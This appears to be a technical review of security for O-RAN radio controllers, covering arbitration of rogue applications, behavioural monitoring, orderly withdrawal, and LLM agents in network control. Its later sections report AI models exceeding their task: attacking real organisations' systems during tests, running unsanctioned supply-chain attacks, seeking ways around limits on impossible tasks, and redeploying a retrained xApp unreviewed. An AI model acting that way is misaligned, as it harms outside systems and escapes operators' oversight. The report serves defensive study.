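QACM has a different weakness because it relies on the applications' own predictions and preferred ranges. An xApp that misstated its needs, by error or by design, could skew the compromise in its favour. Wadud and colleagues mention that a separate xApp could make the predictions instead. If the operator supplied that xApp and set the thresholds, the competing applications would have much less influence over the outcome.

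PACIFISTA has a similar problem. It relies on a manifest from the developer to identify which parameters an application controls, and on a test to determine how the application behaves. A dishonest developer could leave a parameter out of the manifest, or hide code that stays inactive during the test. The operator can deal with omissions by blocking commands for any parameter not in the manifest, but the hidden code would get past PACIFISTA just as it gets past other acceptance tests.

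Software-defined networks offer a precedent for arbitration that accounts for hostile applications. In 2012, Phillip Porras, Seungwon Shin and colleagues presented FortNOX, an extension to the NOX controller that checks each new forwarding rule against the rules already in force before installing it. When a new rule contradicts an existing one, FortNOX keeps whichever ranks higher. Rules from human administrators rank highest, followed by those from security applications and then those from all other applications. Digital signatures prevent an ordinary application from posing as an administrator or a security application.

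FortNOX also catches some conflicts that appear only when rules are combined. An application might get around a firewall by using several rules that each look harmless but together change a message's addresses and deliver it to a forbidden destination. FortNOX tracks the address changes and compares the combined result with the firewall's rules.

Radio controllers could copy the ranking fairly easily. An operator could sign its own rules, such as the list of cells that must always stay on, and no application's command could override them. The check on combined effects would be much harder to copy. A controller can calculate from forwarding rules where a message will end up. But the effect of lowering a cell's power depends on the buildings, the neighbouring cells and where people are, and the controller may only be able to measure it after the command has taken effect.

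## Watching behaviour and withdrawing an application

A command's effect may show only after a base station has carried it out, so the operator has to notice harm quickly and be able to undo it. An energy-saving application could pass every check, stay within its scope and conflict with no others, yet still start giving one neighbourhood poor service.

### What an operator can watch

Riggio recommends tracking each rApp's calls to the platform, the policies it issues, and its use of processor time, memory and network capacity. The base stations' measurements are a fourth source of evidence, which shows how the rApp's decisions affected subscribers. The table gives invented examples of all four for the energy saver.

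| What to watch | Possible warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the platform | It requests data far more often than before | The supplier changed the forecasting method |
| Policies and commands | It closes cells in one neighbourhood much more than elsewhere | Many residents are away on holiday |
| Use of resources | It starts sending large amounts of data | It is delivering a long report the operator requested |
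| Effect on the network | More calls drop near the cells it closed | A nearby site failed |

The effect on subscribers matters most, but it is usually the hardest to trace to one application, as in Riggio's scenario where the operator blames seasonal demand. A change in the policies an rApp issues is better evidence because it can be traced to that rApp.

### Learning what is normal

Any of these signs can have an innocent cause, so the operator needs a baseline, a record of how the application normally behaves. Riggio proposes a mandatory probation period in which the operator monitors a new rApp before giving it full authority on the live network. The O-RAN specifications don't address probation or long-term baselines.

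Bogucka, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies*, describe how to make a baseline for a simpler problem, detecting radio jamming. Their xApp monitors the share of data blocks that a phone fails to receive correctly. The operator first measures this share without a jammer, then uses the results to choose an alarm threshold and the number of blocks to average over. A spectrum analyser can confirm that nobody was jamming the network during these measurements.

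No tool can confirm that a new rApp is trustworthy. If it contains hidden code that stays inactive during probation, the baseline will be clean, and the change in behaviour when the code activates might stand out. An rApp that misbehaves from its first day is a bigger problem, because the monitor will learn the bad behaviour as normal. The operator could check for this by comparing the network's performance before and after installation.

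Probation should also cover varied conditions. If it includes no weekends or stadium concerts, the first concert afterwards will probably cause a false alarm. An update can change an application's behaviour for good reasons, so a new version needs its own probation, though it can be shorter. Riggio recommends updating the baseline continuously but keeping enough history to reveal slow drift.

### How long an alarm takes

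Riggio tested policy monitoring on the same emulated platform as the privacy experiment. One rApp balanced load normally, while another skewed its policies by up to 20% of each setting's normal range. The monitor compared the two streams over windows of 50, 100 and 200 policies, and Riggio averaged the results over ten runs.

The comparison used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the mix of values in one dataset differs from the mix in another. If *q* is the normal share of policies with a given value and *p* is the recent share, the divergence is the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) over all the values. It is zero when the two mixes are identical.

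Suppose an rApp normally sets half of its policies to high priority and half to low. If it recently set three-quarters to high priority, the divergence is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5), or about 0.19 bits. Riggio calculated the divergence for each of five settings, including priority and guaranteed speed, and averaged the results.

Small deviations are hard to tell from normal variation. The alarm threshold was 0.10 bits, which fewer than 1% of normal windows exceeded. At a 10% bias, the average divergence was 0.09 bits over 50 policies, just below the threshold, and 0.31 bits over 200.

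At one policy a second, 200 policies take about 3.3 minutes, and the bad policies remain in force all that time. Many rApps would act much more slowly. An energy saver that issued one policy every 15 minutes would need 50 hours to issue 200. At that pace, limits on each command and alarms for dropped calls are likely to work much sooner.

Even 3.3 minutes is uncertain, because Riggio reports the average divergence but not the share of biased windows that would have set off the alarm. Live traffic might also vary more than the emulator's, which would require a higher threshold or a longer window.

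### A layered defence on the faster controller

The December 2025 framework by Alimohammadi and colleagues combines attestation with two other detectors on the near-real-time controller. One searches messages from base stations for known malicious patterns. The other is a small neural network that detects measurements that don't fit a phone's recent history. The operator sets the controller's response to each kind of alarm in advance.

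| What the framework detects | Available responses |
|---|---|
| A known malicious pattern in a message | Drop the message, block the base station or report the attack |
| Falsified measurements | Drop the data, report moderate or large deviations, and block the base station if the deviation is large |
| Altered xApp code | Always report it, and possibly revoke the xApp's right to send commands or block the xApp |

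The team tested the framework with an emulated radio network. The message inspector found every malicious pattern, which was expected because its rules listed the same 100 patterns that the emulator inserted. The measurement detector caught between 98.0% and 99.4% of falsified records and wrongly flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of genuine ones. The falsified records all came from one type of attack, so these rates may not hold for other types.

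Together, the two detectors delayed data to an xApp by an average of 7.3 milliseconds with 50 phones and 77 milliseconds with 500. The measurement detector caused nearly all of the delay. The xApp ran once a second, so it still finished on time. If the delay kept growing at this rate, it would reach one second at about 6,500 phones, although a faster model or a graphics processor could reduce it. The framework also lets very urgent xApps read unchecked measurements, which leaves them with the least protection.

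The framework doesn't check the commands an approved xApp sends, which is its main gap. The two detectors examine only incoming data, and attestation can't detect harmful behaviour that was already in the approved version. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest adding behavioural analysis, but warn that it would need a profile of each xApp and might cause false alarms.

### False alarms and records

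Even a low false alarm rate can create a lot of work. A day contains 432 windows of 200 seconds, so a 1% rate would produce about four false alarms a day for each rApp. An operator with twelve rApps would have to investigate about 50 a day, and staff might start to ignore the alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of false alarms, but the monitor would miss more real problems.

The measurement detector's false-positive rate of 0.01% is much lower, but it checks far more records. With 500 phones each reporting once a second, it would wrongly flag about 4,300 records a day. These errors are acceptable if the controller only drops the record, since another arrives a second later. Blocking a base station each time would be excessive, and the framework sensibly reserves that response for large deviations.

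Storage should be a smaller problem. An rApp that issues one policy a second produces 86,400 records a day, or 864,000 over the ten-day baseline that Riggio suggests. At one kilobyte each, those 864,000 records would take up less than a gigabyte. (The paper gives 864,000 as the daily total for one rApp, which is ten times too high.)

ETSI's 2025 security requirements include rules on logging in the management system. The operators' priorities published by Deutsche Telekom cover recording and forwarding event logs and protecting them from tampering and unauthorised reading. But even well-protected logs may not show which rApp received leaked data, because the platform doesn't have to record each delivery over R1.

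Policy logs need to include the contents of each policy. On the open-source non-real-time controller, an rApp uses the same type of request to create or change a policy, so a log of request types alone wouldn't show what changed. Keeping the old and new values would help the operator find the cause of a problem and reverse it.

ONAP, an open-source project for network management software, requires security logging for its own containers from the moment they start, and an alarm when log storage is nearly full. O-RAN operators could ask their suppliers for the same.

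### Withdrawing an application in order

An alarm doesn't always justify removing an application. The 2026 attestation study by Alimohammadi and colleagues proposes graded responses. The controller could stop an application from influencing the network but keep it under observation, reduce its permissions, or quarantine it for inspection. If the operator has to shut the application down, it can return only after onboarding again. The study's experiments measured attestation and did not test these responses.

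For a full withdrawal, a sensible order is:

1. Revoke the application's right to send commands and policies.
2. Cancel its data subscriptions.
3. Stop the program and revoke its credentials.
4. Restore safe settings on the network.

An operator withdrawing an application should block its commands first, because they do the most immediate harm. The platform has to reject them as soon as the operator revokes permission, even if the application still holds an unexpired token. The operator then cancels the application's subscriptions so that the platform stops sending it data. Before stopping the program, the operator should save its logs and a copy of its memory for the investigation. Kubernetes normally restarts a container that stops unexpectedly, so the operator has to remove the whole deployment.

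Some xApps need the first two steps done at the same time. If the operator blocks a handover xApp's replies but leaves its subscription in place, the base station will keep pausing handovers until the timer runs out. It may then halt them, which could drop someone's call.

ETSI's *E2 interface* (2024) also lets the controller install a policy in the base station. The base station then applies the policy whenever a specified event occurs, without further input from the xApp. Stopping the xApp's program therefore isn't enough; the controller also has to delete the subscription that installed the policy. Resetting the E2 connection would delete that subscription, but also every other xApp's subscriptions on that base station.

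Deleting a subscription doesn't necessarily reverse changes the xApp made through direct commands. If the xApp lowered a cell's transmit power, someone has to raise it again. The operator needs a record of the earlier value but shouldn't restore it without checking current conditions, because another application may have changed the same setting since, or a neighbouring cell may have closed. A tested set of safe defaults is often better.

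*Towards Operator-Empowered Vulnerability Hotfixing for 5G Radio Access Networks* (Kim, Khooi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an operator install temporary rules in base stations to block known attacks by phones and other radio equipment. Each rule gets an identifier, and withdrawing the rule by that identifier also removes the data it stored. This is a good model for reversible changes, and controllers could track xApps' changes in the same way. Withdrawing a rule still couldn't undo everything it had done, such as disconnecting a phone.

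### Policies that outlast their rApp

By default, the O-RAN Software Community's *A1 policy management API* keeps an rApp's policy until someone explicitly deletes it. This makes sense for trustworthy rApps, because a brief crash shouldn't cancel a useful policy. But a false policy can keep affecting the network after the operator has removed the rApp that issued it.

Restarting the near-real-time controller may not help either. The O-RAN Software Community's *A1 Policy Management Service (from ONAP CCSDK)* keeps a lasting copy of the policies and can resynchronise them after a restart. Unless the operator deletes the false policy from that copy, the service could send it to the controller again.

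The software has a partial solution. According to ONAP, the service supervises rApps and removes the policies of any that become unavailable. A later version of the interface uses ONAP's heartbeat messages, regular signals that show a registered application is still running. This would remove the policies of a registered rApp that crashed or that the operator shut down, but not those of one that kept sending heartbeats along with bad policies.

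It also might not cover every rApp, because the interface lets an application own policies without being registered, and the field that names a policy's owner is optional. An operator should require registration and have the platform fill in the owner from the rApp's verified identity. Staff could then find all of a withdrawn rApp's policies with one search and delete them.

Operators would still have to check what the policies had already caused. An xApp may have changed cell settings to follow a false policy, and those settings may remain after the policy is gone. Any model that learned from the network during that period may also need retraining.

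### Running without the controller

If an operator can't tell which application is at fault, it may want to disconnect the whole near-real-time controller. ETSI's E2 specification requires base stations to function independently if the controller or its connection fails. They should keep providing service, although some extra services that depend on the controller may stop.

This is a design requirement, which some products may not meet. Trend Micro says only that phones should stay connected "in theory", and recommends making sure that the network can still handle traffic when parts of the controller malfunction.

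*RIC-O* (2023) comes fairly close to a test. It describes a system that decides which servers run the parts of a near-real-time controller. In one experiment, a server failure cut a base station off from its control loop, and the system restored the loop by moving the lost components elsewhere. But the base stations were simulated, and the experiment measured the controller's recovery but not whether phones kept their connections.

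Independent operation also depends on the base station staying healthy. In the *VOTA* experiment, a misbehaving xApp overloaded the base station until it crashed or stopped responding. Disconnecting the controller would stop further requests, but the base station might still need a restart.

A base station that keeps operating after the controller disconnects may not go back to its earlier settings. If the energy saver has switched off four cells, they could stay off. An operator should test this with real phones and a busy network, and check calls, handovers and emergency calls as well as whether the base station is still transmitting.

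### What to measure

The operator should time three stages of a withdrawal separately, because a fast alarm is of little use if the harmful commands continue for another hour.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First harmful command or policy | Alarm reaches a person or system that can act | About 3.3 minutes in Riggio's setup, at one policy a second |
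| Time to stop | Alarm | None of the application's commands or policies can take effect | The 2025 framework blocked altered xApps, but the team did not time the response |
| Time to restore | Last harmful command or policy stops | Service returns to its normal range | *RIC-O* restored a control loop, but did not measure phone service |

An operator could rehearse a withdrawal on a test network with a deliberately faulty rApp. The operator would let the rApp issue a harmful policy, then withdraw the rApp and time each stage until the test phones had normal service again. The rehearsal should include cases where the rApp does not shut down on command and where the near-real-time controller restarts halfway through.

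Suppose the monitor raises an alarm after 200 seconds, but the platform checks only whether a token has expired, and tokens last an hour. The rApp could keep sending commands for almost an hour after the alarm. Halving the detection time would save less than two minutes, while checking for revoked permissions on every request could save most of the hour.

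## How AI agents are being placed in radio controllers

An ordinary energy-saving application follows the same steps every night. An AI agent with the same job would start from a written goal, such as "cut power use in this district without dropping calls", and use a language model to choose the steps.

A language model only produces text, so the software around it provides tools, which are functions the model can call by name. A tool might fetch a cell's load or search a log. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then picks the next step. An agent may repeat this loop several times, so its supplier can't predict exactly which data it will read or which commands it will send. According to Mayhoub and colleagues, agents need more than network measurements as input, including written goals, logs, standards documents, tool descriptions and records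 of past decisions.

Designers mostly keep the language model out of the fastest control loops because it is slow and its output varies. *MX-AI* (Chatzistefanidis, Leone and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system that answers an operator's questions about a 5G network and changes the network on request. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a request took an average of 8.8 seconds, in eight steps of about 1.1 seconds each. Even one step would exceed the near-real-time controller's one-second limit. A much smaller model took 1.3 seconds per request, but its answers scored 1.9 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4.1.

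Newer models may be quicker. He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-RAN*, say one call to a leading commercial model typically takes under a second, but they still allow the model only in the non-real-time controller. Elkael, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRAN*, consider the delay acceptable for xApps as well, but not for dApps. They also note that a model may take slightly different actions under identical network conditions, and they leave open whether control by such a model can meet the requirements of safety-critical functions.

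### A model that proposes and a person who approves

*LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (Ngo, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) describes an rApp built to diagnose network faults. Its model, GPT-4.1-mini, can read batches of network events, search logs and measurements, and look up base station settings. The tools for these tasks accept only narrowly defined queries, and none lets the model change a setting.

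The model interprets the events, and can then request more evidence or give the operator an explanation and a proposed change. Separate software runs this loop and ends it after a fixed number of rounds, five in the prototype, even if the model requests another. If a person approves the change, the software writes the new settings to the base stations over O1.

In the test, a robot dog with a camera and a 5G connection walked through the overlap between two indoor cells. The researchers had deliberately made the handover settings too sensitive, so the connection kept switching between the cells. In the published example, the rApp detected the repeated handovers and requested the logs, which showed that signal differences of less than 1 dB were triggering them. The rApp then looked up the settings and recommended less sensitive ones. After a person approved them, the video's frame rate was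 steadier than in a run without the rApp.

This demonstration is useful, but it includes only one run of each kind, and the paper graphs the frame rates without summary figures. The baseline left the fault in place, so the test doesn't show whether the rApp does better than an engineer or a simple script that counts repeated handovers. The researchers also didn't test a wrong diagnosis, which human approval is meant to catch.

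Approval works only if the person approving a change understands it. In the paper's simplified dialogue, the rApp recommends an offset of 4 dB and a waiting time of 320 milliseconds before a handover. The applied settings, however, are given as 6 and 3, without units. Those may be codes used by the base station software, but someone approving a waiting time of "3" needs to know what it means. The dialogue also ends as soon as the new settings are in place, with the rApp saying that handovers should stabilise. Measuring handovers again before closing the case would be safer.

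### Reasoning above, limits below

In the design by He and colleagues, a language model in the non-real-time controller makes changes without anyone approving each one. About once a minute, it reads summaries of each cell's load and each network slice's performance, but not records of individual phones. It then returns a structured file that sets a resource budget for each slice and lists the control programs that should be active.

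Ordinary software checks this file against fixed limits, such as the maximum capacity a slice may have and the minimum service it must receive. If the file breaks a limit, the software discards it, uses a conservative default and logs the rejection. If the model doesn't respond in time, the near-real-time controller keeps using its last approved plan.

The near-real-time controller uses no language model. It works through a catalogue of "skills", such as capping a cell's power or moving capacity between slices. Each skill has a maximum size of change and a way to undo it. Before each step, a gate makes six checks:

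| Quantity | Condition to proceed |
|---|---|
| Predicted risk of breaking a service commitment, *r* | *r* ≤ *α* |
| Uncertainty, *u* | *u* ≤ *β* |
| Use of processing, messages and model time, *b* | *b* ≤ *B* |
| Consistency of the explanation, *c* | *c* ≥ *τ* |
| Number of cells or resource groups affected, *δ* | *δ* ≤ *S* |
| Recent rate of changes, *ρ* | *ρ* ≤ *R* |

If any check fails, the controller takes a smaller step, waits or goes back to a safe setting. A separate rule prevents it from reversing a change until a set time has passed, unless safety requires it, which should reduce the back-and-forth that conflicting applications can cause. The controller also keeps a list of changes whose effects haven't appeared yet, so that it can attribute a delayed fault to the change that caused it.

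The researchers simulated 12 cells and 20 users. They first ran the system without the language model, then added it and left the faster control programs unchanged.

| Type of traffic | Resource use, without → with model | Slowest 1% of packets took at least, without → with model |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile broadband | 68% → 61% | 18.0 → 15.0 ms |
| Low-delay services | 55% → 50% | 9.5 → 7.8 ms |
| Large numbers of sensors | 42% → 39% | 35.0 → 30.0 ms |

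Resource use fell by an average of 8.83% from the starting values. The improvement is consistent, but 20 users across 12 cells is a light load, and the radio model had no buildings or other obstacles. The results table has no margins of error.

In another test, the researchers removed one part of the design at a time. Removing the gate caused the largest increases in energy use, control traffic and number of actions, apparently because large changes had side effects that further changes had to correct. This supports having a gate, but the size of the benefit is unclear because the graph rescales every measure so that the best version scores 0 and the worst 1. A tiny difference therefore looks the same as a huge one.

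The evaluation also omits how often the model broke a limit. The checks would stop a budget above the ceiling but could still accept one within the limits that was wrong for that evening, much as a correctly formatted policy can still do harm.

### A gateway for outside agents

Both designs assume that the operator runs the agent. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where agents on several controllers need to cooperate, or where a partner company's agent requests something from the network. It proposes a RAN Agentic Controller, a software layer spread across the existing controllers and, eventually, the base stations.

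Each host would run a component called a shell, which would let applications on other hosts find and call only selected functions of its own applications. An outside agent would have to enter through a gateway at the edge of the operator's systems, and the gateway would check its identity and the scope of its access. Commands to the radio network would still travel over A1 and E2, or over E3, a proposed interface between dApps and the base station.

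For example, an energy-saving rApp and an xApp could agree through their shells to use fewer of a cell's antennas. The base station would receive operating limits in advance and keep control of the timing. It would never wait for a language model or outside agent before making a scheduling decision, and it would handle late answers itself.

This division of work makes sense, but the proposal is only an architecture. It doesn't specify who approves a change or exactly which data an agent may read, and the paper reports no test of the shells or the gateway. It also assigns the identity and scope check to the gateway, but agents already inside the controllers don't pass through it. A compromised xApp could therefore be a bigger problem than a suspicious partner, unless the shells make similar checks.

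### How much authority other designs give the model

*ORION* (Machado, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to two tasks. When an operator describes a network slice in ordinary language, the model fills in a standard booking form and labels the type of traffic. It must leave blank any field the request doesn't mention. Fixed code then calculates the slice's share of capacity by dividing the requested speed by the cell's maximum and rounding up to a whole percentage. A request for 150 megabits per second in a 400-megabit cell would get 38%.

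The team tested eight model configurations on 100 requests, using an emulated base station. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 produced a usable policy every time and labelled 99% and 96% of the requests correctly. The design uses these labels to choose how the slice schedules its traffic, so a mislabelled request could pass every format check and still get a scheduler meant for a different kind of request.

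*MobiLLM* (Wen, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses several agents to respond to network attacks. The first examines an alert, the second matches it to a public catalogue of attacks and countermeasures, and the third plans a response using tools that people wrote in advance. If the tools can't carry out the countermeasure, the agent passes it to a person as advice. A person has to approve every configuration change, although the abstract calls the system "fully automated".

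The researchers ran ten test cases five times each. The system ranked the correct attack among its top three matches 94% of the time and first 72% of the time, but it called the right tools in only 64% of runs. In one case, it correctly identified an attack that exposes a phone's permanent identity, then proposed a protection that starts only after the point in the connection process where the attack occurs. The plan sounded reasonable, so an approver who didn't know that process in detail could easily have accepted it.

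Chatzistefanidis and colleagues built a system with more freedom to act. The operator's request starts the change, and automatic checks run before it takes effect. GPT-4.1 carried out all ten test commands correctly, but so did the small model that scored 1.9 out of 5 for its answers. Many of the commands were simple, such as deleting a named device. Ten successes are also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails on a quarter of commands would still complete all ten about 6% of the time.

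The design by Elkael and colleagues gives the model more authority than any of the others. A managing agent divides the operator's goal into instructions for other agents, which adjust the network continuously. In one test, the operator announced an emergency and asked for at least 30 megabits per second for each battery-powered camera. The agents slowed down the other users, and the cameras reached 30 to 40 megabits per second. Shortly afterwards, the scheduling agent tried giving the other users more capacity, which briefly pushed the cameras below their minimum. This would be undesirable in a real emergency, although the agent corrected the mistake when the measurements showed the drop.

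Fixed limits restricted what the agents could change. For example, the power agent could change a phone's target signal quality by at most 3 dB per step, and only between −15 and 18 dB. At one decision a second, it could still cross the whole range in 11 seconds. The step limit prevents sudden jumps and gives a monitor a little time to react, but the outer limits do more to contain a persistent mistake.

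In another test, an agent supervised an xApp that predicted when a cell would interfere with another operator's network. The xApp was 97% accurate on a familiar route, but its accuracy fell to 43% when the phone moved into a new area. The agent detected the extra interference alerts, had the model retrained and checked, and deployed the new version without human approval. Accuracy recovered to 95%, but an agent that can do this can also replace an approved application without anyone reviewing the change.

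In *Agentic AI for 6G*, Chatzimiltis, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) also let agents correct a network's security settings without routine approval. One agent checks configurations against O-RAN and 3GPP rules and writes corrections, and a second reviews its work. If they still disagree after a set number of rounds, the system can keep the last configuration known to comply, and may pass the case to a person.

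| Design | What the model decides | What stands between the model and the network | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Analyzer, by Ngo and colleagues | A diagnosis and proposed settings | A person approves each change | Two indoor cells |
| MobiLLM, by Wen and colleagues | A response plan using prepared tools | A person approves each configuration change | Ten test cases from a laboratory network |
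| ORION, by Machado and colleagues | Form entries and a traffic label | Format and capacity checks | Emulated base station |
| MX-AI, by Chatzistefanidis and colleagues | Which command fits the operator's request | Automatic checks | One indoor base station |
| Agentic AI-RAN, by He and colleagues | Slice budgets and active programs | Fixed limits and the six-part gate | Simulation |
| AgentRAN, by Elkael and colleagues | Continuous adjustments and when to retrain an xApp | Numerical limits and automatic validation | Laboratory 5G network and channel emulator |

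A model's authority depends on how much it can decide and whether anyone reviews its decisions. The Net Analyzer's model can propose almost any handover setting, but a person must approve each one before it takes effect. ORION's model can only fill in a form, and its entries take effect automatically if they pass the checks. For routine requests, limiting the model to a form is probably safer than relying on an engineer who is tired from approving dozens of changes.

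### Judging agents that nobody can inspect

When agents from different suppliers exchange conclusions, one agent's mistake can mislead the others, even if every message arrives intact. *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) studies how an operator could judge an agent's credibility without seeing how it reasons. The operator knows which measurements each agent can read, so it can work out which conclusions those measurements support and compare them with the agent's report.

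In Chergui and colleagues' example, a cell has a flood of control messages but little user traffic. The first agent can't see user traffic, yet it rates the load at 70 out of 100. The check penalises this rating because the agent has no evidence for it. A second agent can see user traffic and would have rated the load at about 35, but after reading the first agent's message it reports 52. Chergui and colleagues treat this rating as passing the check because the second agent has relevant data. Examining the second rating alone doesn't reveal that the first agent influenced it.

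They prove that this blind spot has an exact size:

*N*(joint) = *N*(local) + *Φ*

*N*(local) adds up how far each agent's messages depart from what its own data support. *N*(joint) measures the same departure for all the messages together. Both use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Riggio used to compare policies. *Φ* measures how strongly the agents' messages depend on each other. It is never negative, so checking agents one at a time may underestimate the total departure but never overestimates it. Modelling each agent more accurately doesn't remove *Φ*.

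In an experiment with five agents running on Mistral 7B, a small language model, separate checks missed 10% of the total departure when the agents didn't communicate, 13% when they passed messages along a chain and 23% when every agent could read all the others. Missing 23% makes the group look about 1.3 times as credible as it should, since 1 / (1 − 0.23) ≈ 1.3.

These percentages aren't error rates. The agents reached 10% without communicating because all five read the same handover measurement, and agreeing about a correct measurement is harmless. The increase to 23% is more informative because it comes from agents influencing each other. It suggests that an operator shouldn't count five agreeing agents as five independent opinions, especially if they have read each other's messages.

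The credibility score itself also needs care. It divides an agent's confidence by its departure from the evidence, and the paper says that unsupported confidence makes the score collapse. That doesn't always follow from the formula. Suppose, with invented numbers and bell-shaped estimates, that an agent's data support a load of 35 with a standard deviation of 10, but the agent reports 52. If it claims a standard deviation of 2 instead of 10, its confidence term rises 25-fold while its measured departure doesn't even double. Its score becomes about 14 times higher, although the report is just as wrong. An operator could avoid this by basing confidence on the agent's past accuracy. (This doesn't affect the result about the blind spot, because the confidence term cancels out.)

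Reaching agreement also takes time. Assuming 10 milliseconds per round of adjustment, simulated chains of 13 or more agents exceeded the one-second limit, while checks limited to agents within three links took about 300 milliseconds regardless of chain length. Even the small, fast model in the MX-AI tests needed about 160 milliseconds for one step, so these estimates hold only if the agents can adjust their ratings without calling a language model each time.

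### From laboratory to live network

Papers on agents often describe a "live" network, which usually means real software or radios running in a laboratory. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues used one indoor base station and three test devices, and Elkael and colleagues used three commercial devices indoors. None of the papers with a working prototype reports a trial with an operator's paying customers.

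Some of this work has ties to industry. The MX-AI prototype runs on BubbleRAN's commercial platform, two of AgentRAN's authors work at SoftBank, and the lead author of the RAN Agentic Controller proposal works at China Mobile. Operators could also deploy an agent packaged as an rApp the same way AT&T deployed a third-party rApp on its production network in 2025. But these ties don't show that an agent is controlling a public network.

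*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, a survey from August 2026, lists several more designs. One gives agents a shared memory to connect raw measurements with higher-level reasoning.

### Standards for goals, and gaps for agents

Standards bodies have published more about intents, the goals that operators give to automated systems, than about agents. Machado and colleagues describe a 3GPP specification that covers measurable intents, their priorities, feasibility checks and reports on whether the network met them. An ETSI specification sorts conflicts between intents into three levels and sets out how to detect, report and settle them. Another ETSI document covers A1 policies, which might well carry an agent's decisions to the faster controller.

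Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* that ETSI's work on "zero-touch" management aims for networks that detect and repair faults without human intervention. ETSI and the industry association TM Forum also consider explainability necessary before systems can make autonomous decisions. The zero-touch goal is hard to reconcile with designs that require a person to approve every change, though an operator could start with approval and relax it for changes that have proved safe.

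The O-RAN Alliance's research group has studied dApps and proposed the E3 interface, but its reports aren't binding specifications. Researchers have also proposed the RAN Agentic Controller, which isn't part of the O-RAN standard. The AI-RAN Alliance, a separate industry body, has a task group on agents for network operations.

Many of the prototypes connect their agents with general-purpose protocols. The Model Context Protocol lets a model discover and call tools, and Agent-to-Agent carries messages between agents. Ameur and colleagues found that earlier surveys of these protocols cover weaknesses such as prompt injection, in which instructions in the text an agent reads mislead it. Those surveys don't examine how the protocols would work with an operator's control systems.

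He et al. still list standard catalogues of permitted skills, shared records of evidence and machine-readable safety rules as future work. I et al. suggest developing such rules by having independent laboratories test a draft, report where it fails and test the revision. Their example is a deadline for a program that helps schedule radio transmissions. The program might finish its calculation on time but deliver the answer to the scheduler too late. A rule that measures only when the calculation ends would pass that program, so the standard has to specify when timing ends and what the base station does with a late answer.

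## Applying the controls to AI agents in critical infrastructure

An operator that buys an AI agent will probably apply the same onboarding, containers, tokens and alarms to it as to any other rApp. Engineers designed those controls for ordinary programs, and each depends on an assumption about how the program behaves. An agent meets some of these assumptions better than others.

| Control | Assumption about the application | Does an agent meet it? | Closest evidence |
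|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | It will behave in service as it did in the test | Only partly | AI developers' tests and incidents |
| Isolation | It has little ability to find flaws around it | No, if it can run code | Simulated company networks and AI developers' sandboxes |
| Permissions | The operator knows its task in advance | Only if the operator keeps the task narrow | AI developers' tests and internal use |
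| Conflict settlement | The operator knows which parameters it controls | Mostly, for direct conflicts | None, so this is inference |
| Monitoring | It has a normal pattern of behaviour | Weakly | Replays of past incidents |

None of these tests involved a radio controller. They are evidence about agents in general, and applying them to radio networks is an inference.

### Vetting assumes stable behaviour

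Vetting works because the operator runs the same version of a program that it tested. The operator could hash an agent's code, and also the model's parameters if the model runs on the operator's own servers. But several published radio prototypes call a commercial model on its developer's servers, where the developer could change the model without altering the signed package.

Even an unchanged model may behave differently in deployment, because its actions depend on everything it reads. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 systems, and then got into a security vendor's database.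 In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the setting as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

Anthropic acknowledges that its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The tests had never included a security exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When the company later recreated such an exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

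A newer model isn't always safer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra security exercises in which another language model simulated every system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted attacks outside its task more often than two of its predecessors. It ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). An operator should therefore treat a change of model as a new application and onboard the agent again.

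These percentages are weak evidence of how often an energy-saving agent would misbehave, because the developers had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking and the tasks involved hacking. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But a careful developer's acceptance tests missed a serious fault because they left out one kind of situation, and that finding does apply to energy-saving agents.

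If an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, 100 test runs will all show no harm about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The operator would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Repeating a test helps only with the situations it includes, so tests run on quiet nights would not show what the agent does during a stadium concert.

How an agent handles an impossible task is particularly worth testing. Anthropic asks its testing partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for ways around its limits (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A radio network operator could deliberately set such a task on a test network by asking the agent to cut power use by 30% when every cell is full. The agent should report that it can't, and if it starts dropping calls to reach the target, it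 should not advance beyond the test network.

### Isolation assumes a limited ability to find flaws

An ordinary energy-saving application doesn't look for weaknesses in its container unless someone programmed it to. An AI agent might do so without any supplier or intruder intending it, if its tools let it run code and the container keeps it from reaching its goal.

How good agents are at finding such holes became much clearer in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

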